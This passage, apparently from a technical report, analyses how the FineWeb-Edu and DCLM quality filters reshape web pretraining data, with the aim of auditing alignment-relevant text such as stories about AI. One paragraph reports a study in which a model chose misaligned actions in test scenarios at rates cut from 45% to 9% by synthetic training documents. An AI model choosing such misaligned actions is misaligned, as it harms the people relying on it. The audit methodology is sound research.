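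In one experiment, Wettig and colleagues kept each filter's quotas but filled them with pages drawn at random from each category. With DCLM's quotas, for example, 5.4% of the training text was still Creative Writing, but it was a random sample of the pool's Creative Writing rather than the pages DCLM scored highest. They did this with quotas for topics alone, for formats alone, and for both together.

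They trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on each version, using about 29 billion tokens, and averaged its scores on nine multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The baseline was a model trained on random pages from the whole pool. The fraction of a filter's gain that its category mix recovers is

(score with matched mix − baseline) / (score with real filter − baseline)

| Training text | Average score | Gain recovered | MMLU | Gain recovered | Perplexity |
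|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the pool | 51.6 | | 30.3 | | 12.1 |
| **FineWeb-Edu's selection** | 54.2 | | 34.3 | | 14.7 |
| Random pages, same topics | 52.4 | 29% | 32.5 | 55% | 12.6 |
| Random pages, same formats | 52.5 | 33% | 32.8 | 63% | 12.3 |
| Random pages, same topics and formats | 53.8 | 84% | 33.2 | 73% | 12.9 |
| **DCLM's selection** | 55.1 | | 33.4 | | 14.0 |
| Random pages, same topics | 51.8 | 9% | 31.5 | 41% | 12.2 |
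| Random pages, same formats | 52.0 | 16% | 31.4 | 35% | 12.2 |
| Random pages, same topics and formats | 52.8 | 35% | 32.0 | 56% | 12.5 |

Matching the mix of topics and formats recovers 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM's. DCLM shifts formats nearly as far as FineWeb-Edu does, yet matching formats alone recovers half as large a fraction of DCLM's gain as of FineWeb-Edu's. Most of DCLM's benefit must therefore come from which pages it keeps within each category, and a table of topic and format shares doesn't show that.

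Each row is a single training run, so some of these differences could be luck. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through training and finished it three times on different text. The average score over ten similar tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Full repeats would vary more, because these three runs shared most of their training. Smaller runs like those of Wettig and colleagues would also vary more.

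If every average in the table had a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between 84% and 35% would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The noise would have to be about four times larger for the gap to be only two standard deviations, so the main contrast is probably real. The 0.2-point gain from matching DCLM's topics alone may well be noise. The two filters are also closer on MMLU, at 73% and 56%.

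FineWeb-Edu's mix probably recovers so much because it resembles the mix that suits these tests. In a separate experiment, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures, fitted a regression that predicted test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. For MMLU, the search raised Science & Technology to 26% of the text, Academic Writing to 17% and Health to 14%. FineWeb-Edu raises all three more than DCLM does. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the search raised the shares of tutorials and of pages about home and hobbies. FineWeb-Edu halves the share of home and hobbies pages, and the model trained on it scored below the baseline on HellaSwag.

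FineWeb-Edu's choice of pages within its quotas also matters. Wettig and colleagues fixed one mix, optimised for both tests, and filled it in three ways. Random pages gave an average score of 54.6, the pages FineWeb-Edu scored highest gave 56.2, and those DCLM scored highest gave 56.1. With the mix held constant, choosing pages by either classifier's score raised the average by about a point and a half. The gain depends on the mix, so the 84% applies to FineWeb-Edu only with its own quotas.

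Perplexity results support the same conclusion. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out pages from the unfiltered pool, so a higher figure means that the model predicts ordinary web text less well. Training on FineWeb-Edu's selection raised it from 12.1 to 14.7, but training on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats raised it only to 12.9. For DCLM, the figures were 14.0 and 12.5. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for perplexity, the category mix accounts for about a third of the rise under FineWeb-Edu and a little over a fifth under DCLM. By this measure, most of each filter's effect comes from which pages it selects within categories.

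An auditor can't tell from perplexity what kind of work a filter is doing. Some of it is surely cleaning. A filter that kept tidy blog posts and dropped those full of menus and misspellings would raise perplexity on the unfiltered pool without changing what the blogs were about. Wettig and colleagues mention that their categories don't capture properties such as misspellings and factual errors, but that scores for individual pages might.

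### What the filters choose within a category

DCLM selects discussion pages unevenly. In the website lists of Shum and colleagues, Reddit made up 0.53% of the text DCLM kept, but it was not among the 15 largest sites before filtering, which puts its original share at 0.06% or less. Its share therefore rose about ninefold, close to the tenfold maximum at a 10% cutoff, so DCLM must have kept most of the Reddit text. The whole Comment Section format, including Reddit, had a pass rate of only about 22% in Wettig and colleagues' looser selection, so the pass rate for much of the other discussion must have been far lower than Reddit's. The word weights suggest that the filter mainly removed pages with many dates and repeats of "Posted" and "Comments", which lower a page's score, rather than plain exchanges of long answers.

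DCLM's gain in fiction is probably uneven across sites too. The site fanfiction.net supplied 0.12% of the unfiltered text and isn't among DCLM's 15 largest sites, the smallest of which has 0.23%. Its share therefore at most roughly doubled, while the share of Creative Writing as a whole nearly tripled in the other experiment. The cutoffs differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

"AI" is among the 15 words that raise DCLM's score most, which could affect how much alignment-relevant content passes the filter. The weight is presumably high because the instruction data often addresses an AI assistant. The word's influence is 403 in log-odds, before averaging over the page's features. A page of 1,000 words has about 2,000 features (single words and adjacent pairs), so each occurrence of "AI" adds about 0.2 to the log-odds. Five occurrences would add 1.0 and multiply the odds by about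 2.7, other things being equal. Stories and blog posts that mention AI may therefore pass DCLM's filter more often than others in their category, but this also depends on their other words, and Shum and colleagues didn't measure it.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores whole passages rather than giving each word a fixed weight, but it too responds to more than subject matter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Between 6% and 7% of the pages moved above the cutoff of 3, a large share for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text.

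They then sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, using a different classifier from WebOrganizer's. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area, so subject is only part of what the filter selects for. The result is weaker evidence about selection within a format, because a blog post rewritten as an encyclopedia entry might no longer count as a blog post. It does imply that two essays making the same case about AI risk could score differently because one is written in the first person and the other in the neutral tone of a reference work.

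Creative Writing rises to 5.4% under DCLM, so the selection has a far larger share of fiction than the pool. But an auditor can't tell from this whether stories with AI characters passed at the average rate of 43%, at 10% or at 80%. Such stories are a small part of the category, so all three rates are compatible with the same table.

### Benchmark gains and dispositions

The fractions of 84% and 35% from the matched-mixture experiment apply only to test scores. An auditor of alignment-relevant content cares about a model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to predict that an AI assistant will deceive people, and different categories may matter for those. In the mixture that Wettig and colleagues' search found best for MMLU, Creative Writing fell to 0.4% of the text. If fiction adds so little to the scores, a filter could replace one set of stories with another and barely change the averages.

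Stricter filtering can raise test scores while making a model worse at predicting the text that the filter is supposed to favour. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, using several sets of positive examples. One set, like DCLM's, combined OpenHermes and the Reddit explanations. As the selection became stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, while the models' ability to predict the positive examples improved at first and then got worse. The researchers' explanation is that the classifier favours the positive examples that least resemble ordinary web text, and that these happen to be closest to the tests.

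Tice and colleagues found a much larger gap between changes in scores and changes in dispositions. When they added synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, the rate at which their model chose the misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. On questions the documents hadn't been written to match, it fell from 40% to 6%. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks dropped by at most four points. The size of the effect doesn't transfer to filtering, because the documents included thousands written for each test scenario and were far more concentrated than anything a quality filter would let through by accident. But the result shows that a small amount of text can change dispositions a great deal without a comparable change in benchmark scores.

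DCLM's category mix could therefore account for well over or well under 35% of its influence on dispositions. Wettig and colleagues ran only the benchmarks on the models trained on the matched mixtures. Giving those models Tice and colleagues' scenarios would test this directly. If the model trained on random pages with DCLM's topics and formats chose misaligned actions about as often as the one trained on DCLM's own selection, and both differed from the baseline, category shares would be a good guide to this kind of influence.

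## Comparing the released corpora instead of one pool filtered twice

Developers train models on the published FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline, not on the two selections that Wettig and colleagues drew from a single pool. It might therefore seem more direct to sample each published corpus, label the pages and compare the shares. But the corpora already differed before either filter ran. A category's share of a filtered corpus is its share of the pool multiplied by the filter's amplification ratio, so

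share of FineWeb-Edu / share of DCLM-baseline = (share of FineWeb / share of DCLM's pool) × (FineWeb-Edu's ratio / DCLM's ratio)

Differences between the released corpora can come from their source pools as well as their filters. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing about AI assistants made up 0.08% of FineWeb and 0.05% of DCLM's pool, and that FineWeb-Edu's filter cut that share by a quarter while DCLM's left it unchanged. The share would then be 0.06% in FineWeb-Edu and 0.05% in DCLM-baseline. An auditor who looked only at the released corpora would wrongly conclude that FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps more of this writing, relative to other text, than DCLM's does, when it keeps less.

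The two teams made different choices at every step before the filter. The FineWeb-Edu column below describes the original 2024 release, which came from 96 snapshots.

| Step | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl dates | 2013 to 2024 | 2013 to 2022 |
| Text extractor | trafilatura | resiliparse |
| URL exclusions | Blocklist of adult sites | Some filtering of malicious sites |
| Cleaning rules | MassiveText's, most of C4's and three new ones | RefinedWeb's, which include MassiveText's |
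| Deduplication | Whole pages, within each snapshot | Pages and paragraphs, within each of 100 shards |
| Quality cutoff | Score of 3 or more out of 5 | Top tenth of pages |

### Crawl dates

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, describes a pool that covers all of Common Crawl's archives from 2013 to the end of 2022. The pool excludes later crawls to avoid large amounts of text written by language models and to keep some recent text in reserve. FineWeb's crawls run from 2013 to 2024, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb Datasheet*, and the pages that Llama rated to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier came from a 2024 snapshot.

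OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before DCLM's cutoff. DCLM-baseline can therefore include old robot stories and the AI safety writing of the 2010s, but almost nothing about ChatGPT, its competitors or the public argument that followed. FineWeb covers more than a year of that argument and probably contains more pages written by chatbots, some of which may include a model's remarks about being an AI. The published corpora would differ in these ways even if both filters used the same criteria.

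A few recent snapshots are enough to matter. Common Crawl published five in 2023 and FineWeb includes at least one from 2024, so at least six of its 96 snapshots are newer than anything in DCLM's pool. If all snapshots were the same size, and writing about chatbots were *r* times as common in those six as in the other 90, its share of FineWeb as a whole would be

1 + (6/96) × (*r* − 1)

times its share of the older snapshots. If *r* were 10, FineWeb would have 56% more of it, and if *r* were 20, 2.2 times as much. A date effect could easily be as large as most of the filter effects in the single-pool experiment.

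An auditor can remove most of this problem by dropping everything crawled after 2022. This is simple because every FineWeb record includes its crawl date and snapshot name, and the records in DCLM's pool include a crawl date too. A page crawled in 2023 may have been online since 2009, so this also removes some old pages, but nothing that remains can be about events after 2022. The correction matters even more for newer releases of FineWeb, which run into 2025.

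### Extraction, cleaning and duplicates

Li, Fang and colleagues compared the text extractors resiliparse and trafilatura on about 900,000 pages. Resiliparse returned an average of 3,227 characters per page, about 11% more than trafilatura's 2,901. In one example, a 1990 *New York Times* list of antiques markets, trafilatura returned little besides the list, while resiliparse also kept the publication date and a notice about the newspaper's digital archive. On a Stack Exchange page about dashes, resiliparse kept a line naming the users who had marked the question as a duplicate.

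Models trained on text extracted with resiliparse and with trafilatura performed about equally well, and the DCLM team chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster. But the choice could affect which pages pass their filter. Years and words such as "Posted" lower a page's score under the DCLM classifier, and resiliparse leaves more of them in, so a blog post that passes after extraction with trafilatura might fail after extraction with resiliparse. The classifier's negative examples came from trafilatura text. The DCLM team suspects that this helped, because a classifier trained on text full of page clutter might learn to recognise the clutter instead of the content.

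Some of FineWeb's cleaning rules can remove technical writing. Penedo and colleagues adopted C4's rule of dropping any page that contains a curly bracket, which removed 2.8% of the tokens in their test. The rule targets stray program code, but mathematical formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX also use curly brackets, so FineWeb could lose a technical post on AI safety because its formulas survived as LaTeX source. RefinedWeb's rules, which DCLM follows, don't include this one. The *FineWeb Datasheet* warns that FineWeb probably contains little code because of its filtering, so a low share of Software Development pages in FineWeb-Edu would be weak evidence about FineWeb-Edu's quality filter.

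RefinedWeb also excluded Wikipedia and some similar sites, but DCLM's pool doesn't seem to, since Shum and colleagues found plenty of Wikipedia text in it. If DCLM-baseline lacks encyclopedia articles, the cause would therefore be its quality filter rather than a blocklist.

FineWeb's deduplication compares whole pages and keeps or removes each one in full, while DCLM's can also remove individual paragraphs. DCLM uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which word sequences have already occurred, and checks every run of 13 tokens in each paragraph against it. If more than 80% of a paragraph's runs have occurred before, DCLM removes the paragraph, and if the same is true of the whole page, it removes the page. It keeps paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens. If a blogger comments on a widely copied press release, DCLM could therefore remove the press release and keep the commentary, whereas FineWeb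 would keep both.

Neither method removes all the copies of a page that Common Crawl has collected over the years. FineWeb can keep one copy per snapshot, and DCLM can keep one per shard, where a shard is one of 100 equal parts of the data. If pages were assigned to shards at random, the copies of a page crawled 50 times would fall in about 40 different shards, so DCLM would keep about 40 of them.

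### Theme coverage in the published corpora

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a corpus built at the Chinese technology company Meituan and compare it with several others. They labelled 50 million pages from each corpus with 26 themes, adapted from Google's advertising categories and subdivided into 105 finer ones. They had GPT-4o label 500,000 pages, then trained a 300-million-parameter model to imitate its labels.

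Their main measure of breadth is the entropy of the themes, which rises as a corpus is spread more evenly over them. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally common themes that would have the same entropy.

| Corpus | Entropy over 26 themes (bits) | Equivalent number of equal themes | Entropy over 105 categories (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 21.7 | 5.917 |
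| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 20.8 | 6.148 |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 19.8 | 6.122 |
| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 19.6 | 6.075 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 13.3 | 5.477 |

The maximum entropy for 26 themes is 4.700 bits, reached when pages are spread evenly across them. FineWeb-Edu is the narrowest of these corpora. Its three largest themes hold 48.2% of its pages, including 19.0% in Science and 17.6% in Health. CuraWeb's three largest themes hold 26.5% of its pages.

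Because the 105 categories are subdivisions of the 26 themes, subtracting the entropy over themes from the entropy over categories gives the average variety within a theme. It is 1.48 bits for Common Crawl, 1.74 for FineWeb-Edu and 1.81 for DCLM. Both filtered corpora are spread more evenly within themes than the raw crawl, perhaps because the filters remove many similar commercial pages. In DCLM, the gain in variety within themes is larger than the loss between themes, so DCLM is more varied than Common Crawl over the 105 categories.

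Li, Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival corpus, CuraWeb, and they argue that relying on a single quality classifier "inevitably narrows distributional diversity". Their FineWeb-Edu result fits that argument, so independent confirmation would be useful. Self-interest is unlikely to explain their finding that DCLM is slightly broader than CuraWeb on both measures, since that finding doesn't fit their argument.

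In the single-pool experiment, FineWeb-Edu's filter changed the mix of topics much more than DCLM's did, and the published corpora rank the same way. FineWeb-Edu's entropy is 0.71 bits lower than Common Crawl's, while DCLM's is 0.13 bits lower. Arts and entertainment is the dominant theme in the published DCLM corpus, which matches the single-pool finding that DCLM's filter kept far more of the Entertainment topic than FineWeb-Edu's did. Since FineWeb-Edu's narrowness also appears when both filters start from the same text, the filter probably causes most of it.

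Cleaning and deduplication may contribute little to the difference in themes between CuraWeb and FineWeb. In CuraWeb's pipeline, theme entropy stayed between 4.41 and 4.43 bits throughout cleaning and deduplication, and fell only when the developers began selecting pages for their value. FineWeb uses different rules, so the same may not be true of its pipeline.

Counting distinct word sequences gives the same ranking without using theme labels. The FineWeb-Edu sample had 3.2 million distinct sequences out of 14.9 billion, and the DCLM sample had 4.7 million out of 15.6 billion. The extractor may confound this comparison, because resiliparse leaves in dates and user names that would add to DCLM's count.

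However, entropy is a poor guide to alignment-relevant content because it measures only how even the shares are. A filter that swapped the shares of science and entertainment would leave the entropy unchanged but give a model very different text to train on. The 26 themes also don't separate stories from reviews or essays from forum threads, so DCLM's high theme entropy doesn't show how much its filter changes the mix of formats.

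### A matched design

A sound audit compares each filtered corpus with the text its filter selected from. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) compares the topics of English and Romanian web text before and after filtering for educational value. Food & Dining had a similar share in both languages before filtering, but filtering raised it in Romanian and lowered it in English. Someone with only the filtered corpora might have concluded that food takes up more of the Romanian web than of the English web.

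Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu shows the effect of the educational filter, because extraction, cleaning, deduplication and dates are the same for both, provided that both samples come from the same release and the same snapshots. This is easy to arrange because Hugging Face provides each snapshot separately. A small sample drawn across snapshots will rarely contain the same page twice, although long-lived pages have more chances of entering it because they appear in more snapshots. The *FineWeb Datasheet* includes a simulation of the worst case, in which 100 snapshots are exact copies of one another. Almost every page in a random sample of a billion tokens was still unique, but most pages in a sample of a trillion had repeats.

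For DCLM-baseline, the "before" sample should come from the crawl after cleaning and deduplication, not from the raw pool. In one test by Li, Fang and colleagues, deduplication alone removed 36% of the pages and 40% of the tokens. Using the raw pool would count those losses as effects of the quality filter.

These two pairs give each filter's amplification ratio on its own pool, but the ratios are still not fully comparable because the same category can contain different pages in each pool. News in FineWeb includes 2023 explainers about chatbots, which a filter may treat differently from the football reports and election coverage found in both pools. Running both filters on a shared sample, as Wettig and colleagues did, avoids this problem. But their sample came from DCLM's pool, so it ends in 2022 and can't be used to measure how either filter treats writing about ChatGPT's successors.

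An auditor could fill that gap by running both classifiers, which are public, on a sample of FineWeb that includes the later snapshots. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored FineWeb at about 2.5 billion tokens per GPU hour, so a billion-token sample would take about 25 minutes on one GPU. The DCLM classifier is simpler and should need even less computing.

The choice of cutoff depends on the purpose. Keeping the same fraction with each filter, as in the single-pool experiment, compares what the filters select when they are equally strict. Using the published score cutoffs shows what each filter would have kept from the sample. For DCLM, that cutoff is the score that separated the top tenth of its original pool, since the top tenth of a FineWeb sample may begin at a different score.

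Scoring the older and newer snapshots separately would show whether a filter's effect on the mix of topics and formats is stable over time. For example, FineWeb-Edu's ratio for news might be 0.7 on pages crawled before 2023 and 1.1 on later ones. Because the filter, extractor and cleaning rules would be the same for both, the difference would have to come from changes in the news itself or in how websites present it.

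## What quality-score distributions show that category shares hide

A table of category shares covers only the pages that passed a filter, so it doesn't show how the rejected pages scored. Suppose a filter keeps 5% of short stories and 5% of press releases. If most of the rejected stories missed the cutoff by a little and most of the rejected press releases missed it by a lot, a slightly looser cutoff would admit many more stories but hardly any more press releases. An auditor can check for this by scoring every page in the pool, including the ones the filter drops, and plotting each category's scores against the cutoff.

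### Putting two classifiers on one scale

FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts a rating from 0 to 5 and DCLM's returns a probability, so an auditor can't compare their raw scores. Even two probabilities may not be comparable. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares how classifiers trained for different groups of languages score French documents. The cutoff for the top tenth of documents was 0.045 with the French classifier, 0.048 with the Romance one and 0.027 with the Nordic one. A score of 0.03 is therefore in the top tenth for the Nordic classifier but not for the French one.

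Ranks avoid this problem. A page's percentile is the percentage of pages in the pool that score below it, and it means the same thing for any classifier. Su and colleagues combined three classifiers this way, dividing each one's ranking into 20 bands with about 5% of the pages in each.

On a percentile scale the pool is flat, because every band of a given width holds the same number of pages. Let *g*(*u*) be the density of a category's pages at rank *u*, where *u* runs from 0 to 1. A category that scores just like the pool has *g*(*u*) = 1 everywhere. If the filter keeps the top fraction *k* of pages, the category's amplification ratio is

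ratio = (1/*k*) ∫ *g*(*u*) d*u*, taken from 1 − *k* to 1

This ratio is the average height of the category's curve above the cutoff. The curve gives the ratio for every possible cutoff, not just the one behind a table of shares. The auditor weights each page by its length when calculating token shares.

Percentiles hide the size of the gaps between scores, so the raw scores are worth keeping too. In the model card for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, about 8% of 46,867 held-out pages had a rounded score of 0, 61% a score of 1, 24% a score of 2, and 7.5% a score of 3 or more. A page that rises from 1.5 to 2.5 therefore overtakes nearly a quarter of the pages, while one that rises from 3.5 to 4.5 overtakes about 1%. *HERMES* (2026) reports a similar distribution for another corpus, where 70% of about 557,000 pages scored below 1.37.

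### Equal means and different pass rates

Average scores are a poor substitute for the full distribution. The table gives invented scores for two genres, as percentages of each genre's tokens.

| Rounded FineWeb-Edu score | Stories about AI | Forum threads about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 10% |
| **Mean score** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
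| **Pass rate with a cutoff of 3** | 5% | 30% |
| **Pass rate with a cutoff of 2** | 50% | 40% |

The threads and the stories have the same mean quality score, but the threads pass a cutoff of 3 six times as often as the stories. With a cutoff of 2, the stories pass more often.

The cutoff also determines whether a genre's share grows or shrinks. The published version of FineWeb-Edu with a cutoff of 3 keeps 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens, so the amplification ratio would be 0.6 for the stories and 3.5 for the threads. The published version with a cutoff of 2 keeps 36%, and the ratios would be 1.4 and 1.1. The same classifier would therefore reduce the share of AI stories in the first corpus and increase it in the second.

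Some developers set a separate cutoff for each category because score distributions differ between categories. Emami Gohari and colleagues found such differences using a readability formula that adds the number of words on a page to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences. Pages on science, education, technology and medicine tended to score as harder to read than the rest, so a single cutoff risked removing good pages on those subjects. The team therefore took category into account when filtering by readability. *HERMES* describes samplers that keep the top 30% of pages by FineWeb-Edu score within each small group, and *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of each topic by quality.

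Category shares don't show how a filter selects documents within each category. If a filter keeps the same fraction of every category, the shares don't change and every amplification ratio is 1, even though the quality score determined which stories and essays remain.

### How often the classifier misjudges pages near the cutoff

Hugging Face also compared the classifier's scores on the held-out pages with Llama's ratings. The following counts group the results at a cutoff of 3.

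| | Llama rated 3 or more | Llama rated below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier scored 3 or more | 2,679 | 834 | 3,513 |
| Classifier scored below 3 | 1,660 | 41,694 | 43,354 |

The classifier kept 62% of the pages that Llama rated 3 or higher, and 24% of the pages it kept had a Llama rating below 3. These figures give an F1 of 68% for kept pages, but Penedo and colleagues report 82%. Their figure is probably an average over kept and dropped pages, since the F1 for dropped pages is 97% and the two average about 83%. Reading 82% as the F1 for kept pages would suggest that about one in five is a mistake by Llama's standard, when the share is about one in four.

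Most of the classifier's mistakes are near misses. It gave a rounded score of 2 to 96% of the 1,660 pages it wrongly dropped, and Llama gave a 2 to 92% of the 834 pages it wrongly kept. Errors therefore matter most for a genre with many pages just below the cutoff, such as the invented stories. If the scores in the earlier table were Llama's ratings and the classifier made errors on stories at the same rates as on other pages, it would keep about 6% of the stories, and Llama would have rated more than half of those below 3.

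DCLM's classifier has no comparable standard, because nobody rated the pages it learned from. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three tests of both classifiers against quality judgements, including a hand-curated set. Two classifiers trained by Beam's developers agreed better with the judgements in all three. The developers had an interest in that result, but it illustrates that a percentile is a rank by one classifier's standard, not a measure of quality in general.

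### Same category, different pages

Two filters can keep similar amounts of a category without keeping the same pages. Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on a Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. The FineWeb-Edu classifier labeled 5.2 million pages as high quality and the DCLM classifier labeled 7.3 million, but only 1.15 million pages, or 22% of FineWeb-Edu's selection, were on both lists.

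In a larger sample of 13 snapshots, DCLM's classifier selected 11% of the tokens, so if the two classifiers were unrelated, it would also have selected about 11% of what FineWeb-Edu's classifier chose. The actual overlap is about twice that. In the single-pool experiment, both filters raised the share of Nonfiction Writing, by factors of 2.1 and 1.7, but they may have selected largely different documents.

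The websites also differ. Only 368 sites were among the 1,000 largest on both lists. DCLM's classifier selected 36,521 pages from the blogging site livejournal.com and 5,499 from fanfiction.net. Neither site was among FineWeb-Edu's 20 largest, the smallest of which had 4,323 pages.

An auditor can plot each page's FineWeb-Edu percentile against its DCLM percentile to examine the overlap within a category. This matters most for corpora that combine classifiers by taking each page's highest rank, as Su and colleagues do. A story at the 20th percentile on FineWeb-Edu and the 97th on DCLM would fall in one of their top bands, so its average rank would be misleading.

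Data for such plots exist on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) assigned WebOrganizer topic and format labels to 7.75 billion web documents. It also scored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a fastText classifier named after ELI5, the Reddit forum that supplied some of DCLM's positive examples.

### Subject and style in one score

A genre may score low because of its subject or its style. An experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz helps to separate the two. They told a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite texts in the style of Wikipedia, keep every fact, date and name, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. The rewriting raised the mean FineWeb-Edu score by 0.30 points. Two related classifiers by Su and colleagues, trained on ratings from other language models, were more sensitive to style, and their means rose by 0.43 and 0.41 points.

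The paper is inconsistent about what share of pages crossed FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3. The abstract gives about 7%, while the main text gives 6% and attributes "over 7%" to another classifier. The 6% is probably more reliable because it comes from a comparison of all three classifiers.

A rise of 0.30 in the mean can have this effect because many pages score just below the cutoff. Of Hugging Face's held-out pages, 24% had raw scores between 1.5 and 2.5. If those scores were spread evenly and every page gained 0.30, about 7% of all pages would cross the cutoff. But fewer pages score near the top of the range, so an equal gain would carry fewer across, and large jumps by some pages probably account for part of the 6%.

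Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give examples of such jumps in score. A review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, enough to pass. A blog post inviting readers to reply with haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which rounds to 2 and would pass a cutoff of 2. The score of a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

Some sensitivity to style is intentional, because coherent writing is one of the criteria in Llama's rating prompt. A tidier version of the same facts can therefore deserve a higher rating. That doesn't justify passing the tea review, because neither version introduces a concept from a school curriculum.

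Rewriting raised scores especially in some subject areas. In books and literature, almost three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median of the originals. Scores still differed by subject after rewriting, with science among the highest, so a category's score distribution reflects both its subject and its style.

An auditor could use rewriting to estimate how much style and content each contribute to a gap in quality scores. Suppose blog posts about AI scored 0.8 points below encyclopedia entries on the same topic, but only 0.3 below after a model rewrote both in the same neutral style. Style would then account for roughly 0.5 points of the gap. The method is less useful for fiction, because a story rewritten as an encyclopedia entry becomes a plot summary. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz caution that automatic rewriting introduces errors, so their figures are approximate.

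To find out whether the problem began with Llama's ratings, the researchers asked master's students to rate 100 documents using the same prompt, with three students to each document. On average, their ratings were 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the model that rated FineWeb's pages. The researchers conclude that Llama's ratings may be inflated.

The way they chose the documents may have widened the gap. They started with those whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, then sampled evenly across Llama's ratings. An even spread from 0 to 5 has a mean of 2.5, while Llama's mean rating on Hugging Face's held-out pages was 1.3. The sample therefore has an unusually large share of highly rated pages, some of which Llama will have rated too high by chance. A second rater would tend to give those pages lower ratings even if Llama were unbiased overall.

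Uniform inflation wouldn't affect a comparison by percentile, because subtracting 0.77 from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The comparison would be skewed if Llama overrated some genres more than others, and an average over 100 mixed documents can't show whether it does.

### Imitating good text or removing bad text

DCLM's filter appears to select text that resembles its positive examples. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that such filters work differently. As explained earlier, a page's score rises with *r*(*x*) = *p*₊(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), the ratio of its probability among the positive examples to that in the crawl. If the filter keeps every page with a ratio of at least τ, the filtered text has the distribution

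*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) if *r*(*x*) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The positive examples affect which pages pass the filter, but the pages that pass keep the same proportions to one another as on the ordinary web. A hypothetical pool with three kinds of page shows how much the mix of passing pages can differ from the mix of positive examples.

| | Explanations | Forum threads | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
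| Share of positive examples | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of pool | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| Ratio *r* | 25 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Share after keeping the top 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share after keeping the top 10% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Share after keeping the top 22% | 9% | 91% | 0% |

None of the three selections closely matches the mix of the positive examples. Forum threads are absent at the strictest cutoff. They make up most of the text at the other two because the pool contains ten times as many threads as explanations.

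The experiments support the claim that these filters don't simply imitate their positive examples. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one positive set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by classifier score. As they filtered the training text more strictly, models became steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. They also tried importance sampling, which resamples the pool to match the positive examples as closely as possible. With the instruction dataset OpenOrca as the positive set, models trained on the resampled text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on filtered text, but did worse on school science questions.

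Another experiment used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool as a new set of positive examples, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%. A second classifier was then trained to recognise the set, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1% scored 53.8%. Training on text chosen for its resemblance to the positive set therefore worked better than training on the set itself.

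The ratio argument can't explain this gain, however. Every page in the new set is exactly five times as common there as in the pool, so an ideal classifier would give them all the same score, and its top 1% would be a random sample of the set. The gain must come from how a real classifier differs from an ideal one. A simple linear classifier gives its highest scores to pages far from the boundary between the two sets, and the first classifier probably scored those pages highly too.

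Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works largely by removing bad text, but their evidence fits this better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. They grouped pages into bands by score, trained models on separate bands, and tested each model on every band. Models trained on middle bands predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on that text, as expected if the bottom were mostly noise. But these models also did better on the top 5% than models trained on the top 5%. For an audit, this suggests that a genre concentrated in the lowest percentiles may consist largely of messy pages, while differences near the top are more likely to reflect style or subject.

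Page length can also affect the score. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Removing the shortest texts from the positive set didn't correct this, but using shorter web pages as negative examples did. DCLM's positive examples also include instruction data, and the pages its filter keeps are shorter than average. An auditor should therefore compare genres among pages of similar length before concluding that the filter disfavours a genre.

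### Long pages and stance

FineWeb-Edu's classifier can process at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. In reply to divonysus's question, *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, Hugging Face said that the developers cut longer pages off at that limit. In Shum and colleagues' experiment, the average page that the classifier selected had about 5,100 characters, so the score of a page that long would depend on only about the first two fifths of its text. If a page has an article followed by a long comment section, its score may depend entirely on the article.

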